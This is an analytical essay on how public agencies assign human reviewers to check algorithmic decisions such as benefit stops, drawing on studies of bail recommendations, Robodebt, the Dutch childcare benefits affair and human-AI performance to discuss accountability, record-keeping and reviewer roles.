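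People rated decisions about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when an official made them. Ratings of ability and integrity predicted perceived fairness, but benevolence had no significant effect after controlling for the other two. So people may care more about whether an official is competent and principled than whether she is kind. Earlier studies had not found an effect of having an official decide. Yurrita and colleagues think they found one partly because their official made the decision herself instead of supervising a machine. This remains a hypothesis, because they also measured perceptions differently.

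The survey supports giving a person real authority, but it didn't test the effect of a hearing, because the official in the scenario never spoke to the homeowner. Participants were also judging someone else's warning and might have felt differently about their own.

The study also did not measure whether the decisions were right. Participants who believed the description would have given the same ratings to an official who accepted every flag. A claimant can feel fairly treated by a patient officer who then relies on an outdated record and stops money she is entitled to, while another may resent a brusque call from an officer who corrects his record. An agency that surveys only satisfaction would rate the first officer higher, despite the wrong decision.

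### What people need before they can reply

The 21 interviews show why a telephone number at the bottom of a letter is not enough. The researchers showed each participant an invented letter saying the city had found that their home was illegally rented. It was a first warning, which the recipient had six weeks to object to by telephone, and a penalty of up to €21,750 could follow. Participants then saw an information sheet about the system, including the features that had raised their risk score. The street code added 3.87 points and an anonymous report added 2.5.

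All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of features didn't tell them. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. They wanted a *justification*, which connects the decision to a rule and to evidence that the person broke it. The list was only an *explanation* of how the system had reached its score. For the benefits agency, "second employer: high contribution" would be an explanation. A justification would include a statement the claimant could correct, such as "We believe you still earn 600 euros a month from your cleaning job, based on a record from April."

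Someone who had broken the rule would accept the warning if the evidence was good, and someone with a licence could show the licence. An owner who had never rented out the home would find it hardest to reply, because it is difficult to prove that something did not happen. In that case, the authority should first show its evidence, such as a booking, instead of asking the owner to prove innocence.

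Participants who knew little about AI mostly didn't want to know how the system worked, because they couldn't see how knowing would help them object. Those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to question the weights and how developers had built the system. A reviewer should therefore start with the reason for the decision and offer technical detail to anyone who asks.

All 21 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and a few said they would not have read the information sheet if the interview hadn't required it. Many claimants would probably need more help than these people did.

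### What advisers learn from students

Better evidence that conversations bring out useful facts comes from Georgia State University. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied a programme in which software flagged at-risk students and specially trained advisers met with them. The programme was part of a randomised trial that included 1,037 Georgia State students who entered in 2016. After four years, students in the programme had grade averages 0.16 points higher than the control group and had earned six more credits.

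The trial tested the whole programme, so it can't show how much the conversations contributed. Each adviser in the trial had about 150 students, compared with about 300 across the university, and the extra attention may explain much of the gain. None of the ten other institutions in the wider trial had significant positive results. Several had struggled to keep enough advisers or carry out the programme as planned.

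The advisers' notes show more about the role. One student had a health condition that made long walks difficult, so the adviser looked for classes close together. Another was at college only under pressure from a father who had never been able to go, so the adviser looked for courses that might inspire the student. A third had missed an appointment while sorting out a refund that had gone to the wrong bank. A risk score based on school grades and family finances would not contain any of this.

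Advisers listened to students but did not always do what they wanted. One adviser let a student drop a maths course and take it in the summer, after hearing why the student was struggling and checking that the plan was realistic. Another student wanted a break from maths but needed more credits, so the adviser strongly encouraged that student to take the course.

Schechtman and colleagues also tried to measure whether advisers used such facts well. They call an action *expertly targeted* if it meets three conditions: it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of something the algorithm lacked, and it works better because of that fact. They proved that records of students' data, advisers' actions and later results can't establish this by themselves, because different causes can produce identical records. So they tested for something weaker:

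1. They paired students who looked nearly the same in the university's data when they enrolled.
2. They randomly swapped the advisers' recorded actions within these pairs, many times over.
3. They checked whether the real actions matched the students' later results more closely than the swapped ones did. If so, the actions were related to the results in a way that the data alone could not explain.

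Five of the 20 types of action passed. They made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded actions, so the researchers estimate that 67 percent were potentially expertly targeted.

That estimate is generous, because it counts every action of a type that passed. One of the five types was recommending a schedule, which advisers did for most students, and students who ask about next term's classes probably intend to come back anyway. Three of the types were associated with worse results. The notes suggest that advisers used these for students in trouble, but bad advice could also explain the numbers. The researchers had no access to the risk scores either, and they call their evidence suggestive. It supports the view that students tell advisers things that matter, but it doesn't show that two thirds of the advisers' actions helped.

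Benefits officers can also expect to learn less from each call than student advisers do, and they will have to check more of what they are told. A student usually gains by being open with an adviser, while a claimant who may lose money has a reason to hide things.

A language model could do some of the asking, since it can put the same questions to every flagged claimant at any hour and in the claimant's own language. Schechtman and colleagues think people may still reveal sensitive facts only in a relationship with another person, and a woman in hiding may well not tell a chatbot why her address is missing. The people interviewed about holiday rentals generally preferred a human reviewer, partly because they thought AI could not change the result. Whether software can change the result depends on what the agency allows it to do, and the same is true of an officer.

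### Unequal voices and officers without power

People who are good at dealing with officials will gain most from a conversation. Suppose that of the 100 wrongly flagged claimants, 50 argue well and 50 struggle because of illness, poor language skills or fear of the agency. If calls clear up 45 cases in the first group and 20 in the second, wrongful stops fall from 100 to 35. Both groups are better off, but the second group now makes up 30 of the 35 people who still wrongly lose money, compared with half before the calls.

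Ending the calls would restore equality by harming 65 people. It would be better for the officer to do more of the work herself. She can ask everyone the same specific questions, such as whether a job has ended, bring in an interpreter, and get the proof from the employer instead of waiting for the claimant to find it. Citron similarly proposed that, for automated systems, a carefully structured *inquisitorial* model in which the authority looks for errors itself should partly replace an adversarial process that depends on each side arguing its own case. Many interviewees also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge to help them.

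Contacting claimants can also burden them. The interviewees agreed that correcting the system's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One said that employees should contest the output before sending any letter. The officer should therefore search the agency's own records first, and call only when she has a question that the claimant can answer. An unanswered call doesn't show whether the flag is right, so she should not count it against the claimant. These rules reduce the burden but don't remove it, so an agency still has to weigh a ten-minute call against the months that an appeal might take after payments have stopped.

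A sympathetic officer with no power could do more harm than no officer, because she may make a bad decision easier to accept. Tyler's work suggests that people comply more readily after a procedure that seems fair, so an agency could use politeness to discourage appeals. The survey is somewhat reassuring, since goodwill alone did not predict perceived fairness. But participants had only a written description of the official's role, and an agency could describe a powerless officer in the same words.

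The remedy is to let the officer change the result, and to record what the claimant said and what the officer checked and changed. If 300 calls in a row change nothing, either the flags are very accurate or the calls are a formality, and someone should recheck a sample of the cases to find out which. If an officer can't change a result, she should say so at the start of the call and put the claimant in touch with someone who can.

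The conflict with impartiality is harder to resolve. An officer who acts for the claimant may stop looking for evidence against her, but the agency also has a duty to other claimants and to taxpayers. The officer can partly avoid this conflict by helping the claimant state her case without wanting it to succeed. The officer can ask about the protected address, explain which proof would settle the matter, and still stop the payment if the register shows that the claimant has moved abroad. Escalating a case on someone's behalf can also be impartial if the officer passes on the unfavourable facts too.

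Answering to the affected person works less well when a decision affects several people whose interests conflict. In a child welfare case, a parent may want the investigation closed while the child needs it to continue, and one worker can't act for both. She can hear each of them and decide impartially, but an independent advocate should then speak for the child. When families compete for a fixed number of homes, new facts that move one family up the list also move another down. A housing officer can fairly correct a plain error for a family that calls, but if she gives weight to that family's hardship, she should ask the other families near the cut-off the same questions.

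## Who is accountable and who is in control under each position

An officer who phones a claimant can explain why the agency wants to stop her payment and can correct a wrong entry. But the officer did not decide that the tool should count holiday pay as regular income, and may not know who did. The three positions give reviewers different duties, so they also differ on which questions reviewers can fairly be asked and which someone else should answer.

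### Tracking and tracing at the benefits agency

An agency can turn tracking and tracing, the two conditions of meaningful human control, into practical tests. For tracking, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. A system must get the right result, and that result would have to change if the relevant facts or reasons were different. One of their examples is an image classifier that sorted photos of wolves and huskies correctly by detecting snow. Most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, so the classifier would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

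The test covers the staff as well as the tool, so a reviewer can supply tracking that the tool lacks. In the holiday pay cases, exception-only review fails because the payment stops just as it would if the money were wages. Discretionary review can pass if the officer reads the payslip. For the claimant with the protected address, only the counterpart role reliably tracks why the field is blank.

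This doesn't rule out exception-only review. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the system to respond to the reasons of a legislator or designer instead of the reviewer's, and they accept that somebody has to set a reasonable threshold for reliability. If a tool applied the income rule correctly and the triggers caught most of the remaining errors, exception-only review might track the legislature's reasons better than twenty officers who each read the law differently. This defence depends on the tool being right about ordinary cases, which this agency's tool is not.

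Tracking can also succeed at one level and fail at another. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio that distinguishes *proximal* reasons, which are narrow and close to the action, from more distant ones. An officer may follow the proximal reason by stopping a payment whenever income exceeds the limit, while the scheme fails in its wider purpose of keeping poor families housed. An agency that checks only whether each stop followed the rule would not notice this failure.

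Someone can be in control of a system and still have bad aims. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is therefore culpable. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also reports a stricter view, on which control requires the system to respond to good reasons, not just to the reasons of the person in charge. The first view seems more useful for assigning responsibility. If an agency wanted to save money and got a tool that does so by stopping valid claims, it shouldn't be able to argue that it wasn't in control because its aims were bad.

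Tracing requires at least one person who both understands what the system can do and realises that others may hold them responsible for its effects. This condition can fail even when everyone acts reasonably, because the two kinds of understanding can end up in different people. At the benefits agency, the tool's engineers might know that it can't tell holiday pay from wages, but assume that officers will check. The officers know that their names are on the letters, but assume that the engineers tested the tool.

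Each position needs a different person to close this gap. Under exception-only review, that person must be a manager who knows which errors look ordinary, because officers are not looking for them. Under discretionary review, an officer can satisfy tracing for her own cases if she knows which records the tool used. The counterpart role gives the claimant a person to question, but that person may not understand the tool, even if they are easy to reach.

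### What to ask of the reviewer, the manager, the designer and the vendor

According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), tracking and tracing are high-level requirements that still need to be translated into properties of actual systems. For accountability, the most useful way to do this is to list who decides what, because people can fairly be asked to justify only the decisions they had the power to make.

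| Person | What they decide | What they should be able to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The result in one case, within the powers and time she has | What she read, whom she asked, and why she accepted or overrode the output |
| Manager | Whether to use the tool, what reviewers must check, and how bad a wrongful stop is compared with a wrongful payment | Why this tool is acceptable, why the agency expects staff to catch its errors, and what happened after complaints |
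| Designer | Which data the tool uses, how it defines terms such as "income", and what the screen shows | Why holiday pay counts as income, and which kinds of case the tool handles badly |
| Vendor | What it tells buyers about the tool and how it responds to faults | Its test results, the limits it knew about, and what it did with fault reports |

The reviewer depends on the designer, who may work for the agency or the vendor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who operate a system should check beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. For example, an officer could ask on her first day whether she can see the payslips behind an income figure. If she can't, the designer has to explain why the screen doesn't show them, and the manager has to explain why the agency uses the system anyway.

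The reviewer is accountable for more under each successive position. Under exception-only review, it is fair to ask an officer why she failed to notice that a birth date was in the future, but the manager should answer for a stop based on an ordinary flag, because the manager told her to follow it. Under discretionary review, she answers for her reading of every file, as long as she had the time and authority to read it properly. In the counterpart role, she must also answer the claimant directly, which is fair only if she can change the result.

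### When the nearest person takes the blame

If nobody settles these duties in advance, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it, so that the technology still appears sound.

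One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident.

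Her second case, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, shows how official testing can produce the same effect. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover itself causes a crash, only the pilot can officially have failed. A benefits agency makes this mistake if it tests the tool's accuracy but not whether officers can catch its errors.

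Elish doesn't think operators always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who reported pain, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. Wrongful benefit stops also come to light slowly, which may give investigators time to find the real cause if somebody kept evidence of what the officers saw.

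Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes how organisations can build this mismatch into a job through what he calls *quasi-automation*, where a person is included in an automated process only as a rubber stamp. Some border police receive the names of passengers whom an algorithm has picked out using airline records and social media data. In theory they may ignore a name, but Wagner thinks they search almost everyone the algorithm suggests, partly because the police use the results to calibrate the system. He notes that EU border guards have about 12 seconds on average to assess a traveller. The officers are personally liable for a wrongful search, but no framework exists for holding the software's developers liable.

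Wagner suggests seven signs of quasi-automation: the person has little time, few qualifications for the task, little support, poor access to information, no real authority, a need to adapt to the system when it should adapt to them, or heavy personal liability. He includes liability because an organisation may have hired someone mainly to have a person to blame. He also counts rare disagreement with the system as evidence that the person lacks authority. That is unfair to careful reviewers of a very good tool, but his main conclusion still holds that people with little power over a result should not carry much liability for it, and that the legal safeguards for full automation should extend to quasi-automation.

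A wrongful arrest in Detroit fits both accounts. Police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Green (2022) recounts in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but they had not chosen to use the system.

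### How a recommendation changes what a mistake costs

A recommendation can also shield the person who follows it from blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence of this in Kentucky, where judges set bail after a short telephone call with a court official. Before June 2011, the official could tell the judge whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. A new law then added a recommendation not to require money for release if the risk was low or moderate, but no recommendation if it was high. The risk calculation stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

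Judges seem to have used this recommendation as more than information about risk, because they could already hear the risk level and still changed their decisions. Decisions not to require money rose by 15 percentage points from 31 percent in low- and moderate-risk cases, with no similar rise in high-risk cases.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase could come from judges who were hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already used risk levels in about 80 percent of cases, and adjusted for the rest. For cases just below the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Only about 16 percent of decisions near that line are lenient, so the rise is roughly five or six percentage points. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for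 defendants with minor charges and no risk factors, for whom the label "low risk" would give a judge no new information.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the harm that mistakes do to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defendant has a 25 percent chance of offending if released, and that the resulting criticism would do the judge 10 units of harm. The expected harm to the judge from release is then 2.5 units. If requiring money does the judge 2 units of harm on average, the judge requires it. If a recommendation to release cuts the harm from criticism to 6 units, the expected harm from release falls to 1.5 units and the judge releases the defendant, although the chance of an offense is still 25 percent.

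The data fit this account but don't prove it, because Albright could not observe what judges feared. Some may have deferred to the legislature's wishes or avoided having to give a reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers some support for the account. It reports that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct rates barely changed, so public scrutiny seems to have made the judges follow the algorithm more closely without noticeably improving their decisions.

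Kentucky's recommendation favoured release, but the benefits tool recommends stopping payment. An officer who follows a wrong flag can point to the tool's recommendation, but if she overrides a correct one, she alone is responsible for the wrongful payment. She therefore has a reason to accept doubtful flags, even if she has full authority to override them and knows exactly how the tool works. That reason is stronger if the agency asks officers to justify only their overrides.

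### Whether to rely on reviewers at all

Green thinks better-designed duties for reviewers can't solve the underlying problem. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues these policies share two flaws.

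The first is that they require something people can't reliably do. Staff override good recommendations and follow bad ones. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more. Green considers it a deeper problem that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than predicting.

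The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that a promise of human review makes a faulty tool look safe, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have to improve or reject. In Green's example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could see risk scores when sentencing, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. The court upheld the sentence in question because the judge would have imposed it anyway. But a score can't improve sentencing if it never changes a sentence, and Green argues that if the court didn't trust the scores enough to let them affect sentences, it should not have let judges see them.

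His alternative is *institutional oversight*, in which an agency has to justify a tool before using it:

1. The agency asks whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the tool is.
2. It considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is for that decision. A trustworthy tool can largely decide matters that need little discretion. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is poor, people should decide without it. In between, people decide by default, and the tool comes in only if research shows that it helps them.
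3. It tests whether staff using the tool make better decisions, first in experiments with members of the public and then with practitioners. It also plans how to monitor them afterwards.
4. It publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

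One reply to the first flaw Green identifies is that the evidence on reviewers is more mixed than he suggests. Hotline workers in Allegheny County compensated for many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges, and the later Colorado trial found signs that children were safer when teams could see a score. He could answer that he wants agencies to produce exactly this kind of evidence, for their own tool and staff, before they rely on it. That answer seems right, but it means he is asking agencies for proof rather than arguing against reviewers.

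Another reply is that reviewers have purposes besides catching errors. Green's evidence is mostly about whether people improve predictions, so it has less bearing on an officer who hears a claimant because the claimant has a right to be heard. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, rejects this defence too, concluding that the European right has failed at all the purposes he considers, from accuracy to individual dignity. He wants the law to move from protecting human decisions to supporting human agency in other ways. Even so, a claimant with a protected address still needs to be able to tell a person about it.

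Under Green's proposal, approval can give false comfort, just as review can. A council might approve the benefits tool after reading an impressive accuracy report that omits holiday pay, and managers could then cite the vote in their defence. Some faults also begin after approval, as the Allegheny glitch did. Testing before adoption is still worth requiring because it makes the people who chose the tool answer the main question. But it doesn't replace reviewers who can find what the tests missed, or managers who have to listen to them.

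### What to write down

A manager can't listen to findings that nobody recorded, and an officer can't defend herself if the only surviving evidence is her signature. For each case, the record should contain four things. Here is an override in the holiday pay example:

- The output she saw. "Stop payment. Income 2,900 euros in May, limit 2,000. Tool version 4.2, opened on 3 June after I noted my own view."
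- The information she added. "The payslip on page 6 shows 1,800 euros in wages and 1,100 in annual holiday pay."
- Her decision and reason. "Override. Holiday pay does not count as regular income. Cause: wrong type of income."
- Who was told. "Claimant by telephone on 3 June. Fault report to the person responsible for the tool on the same day."

Software can fill in the first entry. It should save the screen as the officer saw it, because a later version of the tool may show something else. To understand what the operators did at Three Mile Island, it is essential to know about the misleading indicators. The equivalent here is an income figure displayed without a note that it included holiday pay.

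An officer who accepts an output also needs to record a reason, even if it is only one line, such as "Payslips on pages 3 to 5 show regular wages of 2,400 euros." This partly corrects the incentive that Albright describes, because she has to explain herself even when she follows the tool. A tribunal can also see from the reason whether she checked the income or only agreed with the score. Under exception-only review, an honest entry may be "No trigger found, followed under the standing instruction", and any further questions then rightly go to the manager who wrote the instruction.

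Reasons for an override have to be specific enough for someone to check. In Kentucky, a judge could override a recommendation by citing "flight risk" without saying which fact raised the concern. But if the form is long, officers will paste in stock sentences. A short list of causes with one free-text line for the evidence is a sensible compromise, and it makes it possible to count how often each cause is given.

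### From one correction to a changed tool

Counting matters because an override repairs one decision and leaves the tool as it was. Suppose ten officers share the 500 monthly flags, and each one finds and corrects six holiday pay errors. Each thinks of it as an occasional nuisance. The agency has 60 errors a month, and will have another 60 next month. A route from the officers to someone who can stop the tool could work like this:

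1. One named person counts overrides, successful appeals and complaints by cause every week.
2. When five cases share a cause, this person suspends all stops that depend on it. Claimants keep their payments while the agency investigates.
3. The designer confirms the fault and corrects it, or explains in writing why it isn't one.
4. The agency searches its past decisions for the same fault and repays people without waiting for them to complain. If the fault has existed for a year and nobody caught it, that means 720 people.
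5. The officers who reported the fault learn what happened, and so does the vendor, whose other customers may have the same problem.

The number five is arbitrary, and a single case should be enough if the harm is severe. The power to suspend is more important than the exact number. If the named person can only write to a manager whose budget depends on the savings, the manager may not pass the reports on, so officers also need a route to an auditor or ombudsman outside the agency.

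The three positions provide different information for this process. Discretionary review produces overrides with reasons, and the counterpart role adds information from claimants. Exception-only review produces almost no information about errors that look ordinary, so it has to rely on appeals and random checks to find them.

Affected people can also combine their cases. A claimant who wins an appeal gets her own money back, but a welfare rights group that brings 30 similar cases can show that the tool is at fault. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 such disputes, ranging from individual complaints to class actions, strikes and public protests. In one, British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their A-level grades.

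Institutions often resisted by denying responsibility or harm, restricting ways to complain, defending the algorithm, keeping it opaque, or offering small concessions and delaying. Success was often partial or reversible. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented and mostly prominent cases, so their study can't show how often challenges succeed. They advise challengers to record harms early, find out which companies and agencies supplied each part of the system, and keep up the pressure after a promise of change. An agency that wants to hear about faults can make challenges easier by accepting joint complaints and naming the person who must answer them.

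### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when neither staff nor claimants can get a faulty method stopped. From 2015 the government used annual tax records to look for people it had overpaid in benefits, spreading each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and properly claimed benefits while out of work for the other half, appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. The government could then treat the benefits as a debt unless the person proved otherwise.

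The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the scheme's online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The scheme issued debts based on wrong or wrongly applied data without review. The system tracked the government's wish to recover money but not when people had earned their income, which mattered most.

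People inside the government had noticed problems. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes an assistant director, Tenille Collins, who had reservations as early as 2014 because officials were putting the proposal forward without testing it. Other public servants told the Commission that they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal and kept using the method on everyone else. The scheme continued until 2019, when a Federal Court challenge forced the government to concede that such a debt was unlawful.

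In its response to the Commission, the Australian Government said that ministers of the former government were ultimately responsible, and that checks within the public service should have stopped the scheme long before the court did. It accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Commission wanted agencies to tell people when a decision about them is automated and how to challenge it. The Commission also wanted those who develop, deploy or operate such systems to be accountable for them.

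Human reviewers did not prevent the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. A risk model helped select applications for staff to check, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. The tax administration also interpreted the law as all or nothing, so parents who could not prove they had paid their own small share of the childcare costs could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. A caseworker who followed this interpretation would reach the same harsh result however carefully she read the file.

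*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a Dutch parliamentary committee's report on the affair from December 2020, found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the tax administration. In 2017 the National Ombudsman had called for compensation for a group of parents whose benefits had been stopped, and Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, had advised her superiors that it had acted wrongly towards them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. Parents who appealed had little success, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021.

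## Choosing a role for staff in a given decision

An organisation has to decide what role it wants its staff to play before it chooses how they should review an algorithm's outputs. The Dutch caseworkers' role, for example, was to apply a harsh rule.

### What the person is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who require a human in an automated process rarely say what that person should do. Without knowing the purpose, nobody can tell whether adding the person has worked. The paper lists nine possible roles. The last column matches these to the three positions, but that matching is a matter of judgement and not part of the paper's list.

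| Role | What the person is there to do | Position that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong outputs, fit them to the situation, or counteract bias | Discretionary review, or the counterpart role if only the affected person has the facts |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Exception-only review |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Discretionary review or the counterpart role |
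| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person | Counterpart role |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Discretionary review or the counterpart role, if the reviewer has real power |
| Stand-in | Show that the organisation has done something about automation | None |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Any, if nothing happens until the reviewer acts |
| Warm body | Keep a human job | None in particular |
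| Interface | Help people use the system | Counterpart role |

One person can fill several roles at once, and some roles have nothing to do with accuracy. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many of the humans in automated processes today are stand-ins. If an agency wants only a stand-in, none of the three positions will improve its decisions, and it would do less harm by admitting that the process is automatic.

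Roles can also conflict. Friction protects a claimant if it delays a decision to stop her payments, but it hurts her if it delays her first payment. The corrective role alone covers several jobs, one of which is catching broken-leg cases. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a medical tool that calculates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The calculation is sound for most patients, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions.

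### What to find out about the decision

Once the purpose is clear, the choice depends mostly on whether staff have information the tool lacks. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, separates three possible influences on a judge's prediction: recorded facts that the tool also has, facts about the case that only the judge sees, and noise, such as the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner. Discretion improves predictions only if the judge's extra facts help more than the noise hurts.

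In a large bail study by Kleinberg's research team, the noise in judges' decisions seems to have outweighed the value of their private knowledge. Judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 percent risk. A model that the researchers trained only to imitate the judges lacked both their noise and their private knowledge, yet it did better than they did at reducing crime.

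To help choose a role, a manager can collect the facts that led officers to override the tool last month. If most were in the file but not in the tool's data, discretionary review makes sense. If officers learned most of them from claimants, the agency needs the counterpart role. If officers relied mainly on impressions, exception-only review is safer.

The cost of each error matters too, since it determines how sure an officer must be before she overrides a flag.

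Some decisions also involve a value judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that deciding what level of risk counts as "high" is a choice about values. An agency should settle that kind of question once for all its staff, but officers have to judge case by case whether stopping a family's payment would cause hardship that the law recognises.

The role of staff should also depend on whether the agency can undo a mistake. Back pay restores a claimant's bank balance, but it doesn't return the flat she lost when she couldn't pay the rent. Having staff who respond quickly to objections may be enough when a mistake is easy to reverse, but otherwise staff must review the decision before it takes effect. The same applies to decisions not to act, because a child welfare worker who wrongly closes a case may not get another chance to protect the child.

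Finally, the number of cases limits how much review is possible. If an officer has about 140 working hours a month, spending an hour on each of 500 flags a month takes between three and four officers. For 5,000 flags it would take about 36, and if an agency promised such a review without hiring them, its staff would end up approving flags without properly checking them.

### When people and AI do better together

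Organisations often test a tool by comparing staff who use it with staff who don't. This leaves out the tool on its own, which might do better than either group. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

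People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the arrangement was close to discretionary review.

The average hides a large difference. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks:

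| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the bird results, where even an AI less accurate than the participants raised their accuracy by nine percentage points.

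Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. The update covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI beat people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. The update left out simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures are a better guide for an agency that uses a risk score, and the 2026 figures are better for one whose tool drafts decisions.

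These averages may understate how well staff and algorithms perform together when staff can learn from their mistakes. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants got explanations without this feedback, the person and algorithm together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.3), but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no gain. No experiment had varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Still, a benefits officer who stops a payment and never hears what happened is working without feedback, which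 is the less promising condition.

Applying either analysis mechanically would be a mistake, because an officer can telephone a claimant for more information, an option that participants judging hotel reviews did not have, and because ordinary accuracy scores treat both kinds of error as equally bad. The experiments do support Green's objection to having staff judge a tool that predicts better than they do, at least when staff and the tool use the same data.

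### How German banks divide the work

Banks in Germany give staff different roles within the same decision. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, examined consumer loans of up to about one million euros. The researchers held a round table with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders.

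The banks' software applies fixed rules to an applicant's finances and shows the result as a traffic light, with green for approve, red for reject, and yellow when it can't give a clear recommendation. Front-desk advisers help customers enter their details correctly, which is the interface role, and in practice have no discretion over clear green or red results. Yellow applications go to a risk analyst, who reviews each one individually and may disregard the rating. Analysts usually make only one or two decisions a day, according to the institute's German report on the same research, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025). Staff at a higher level re-examine a red application only if an adviser spots an exception or the customer asks.

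Züger and colleagues propose adding a *special case handling* role to the list by Crootof and colleagues, for staff who recognise that a case doesn't fit the system and take it through another route. One adviser described a man who had taken severance pay ten months before his pension began. The money would easily last until then, but the system treated him as having no income. In another case, parents on parental leave got a mortgage because a caseworker told the adviser to process their application manually. Züger and colleagues would also widen the resilience role to cover the yellow light, where the system is working but refers the decision to staff because its result is uncertain.

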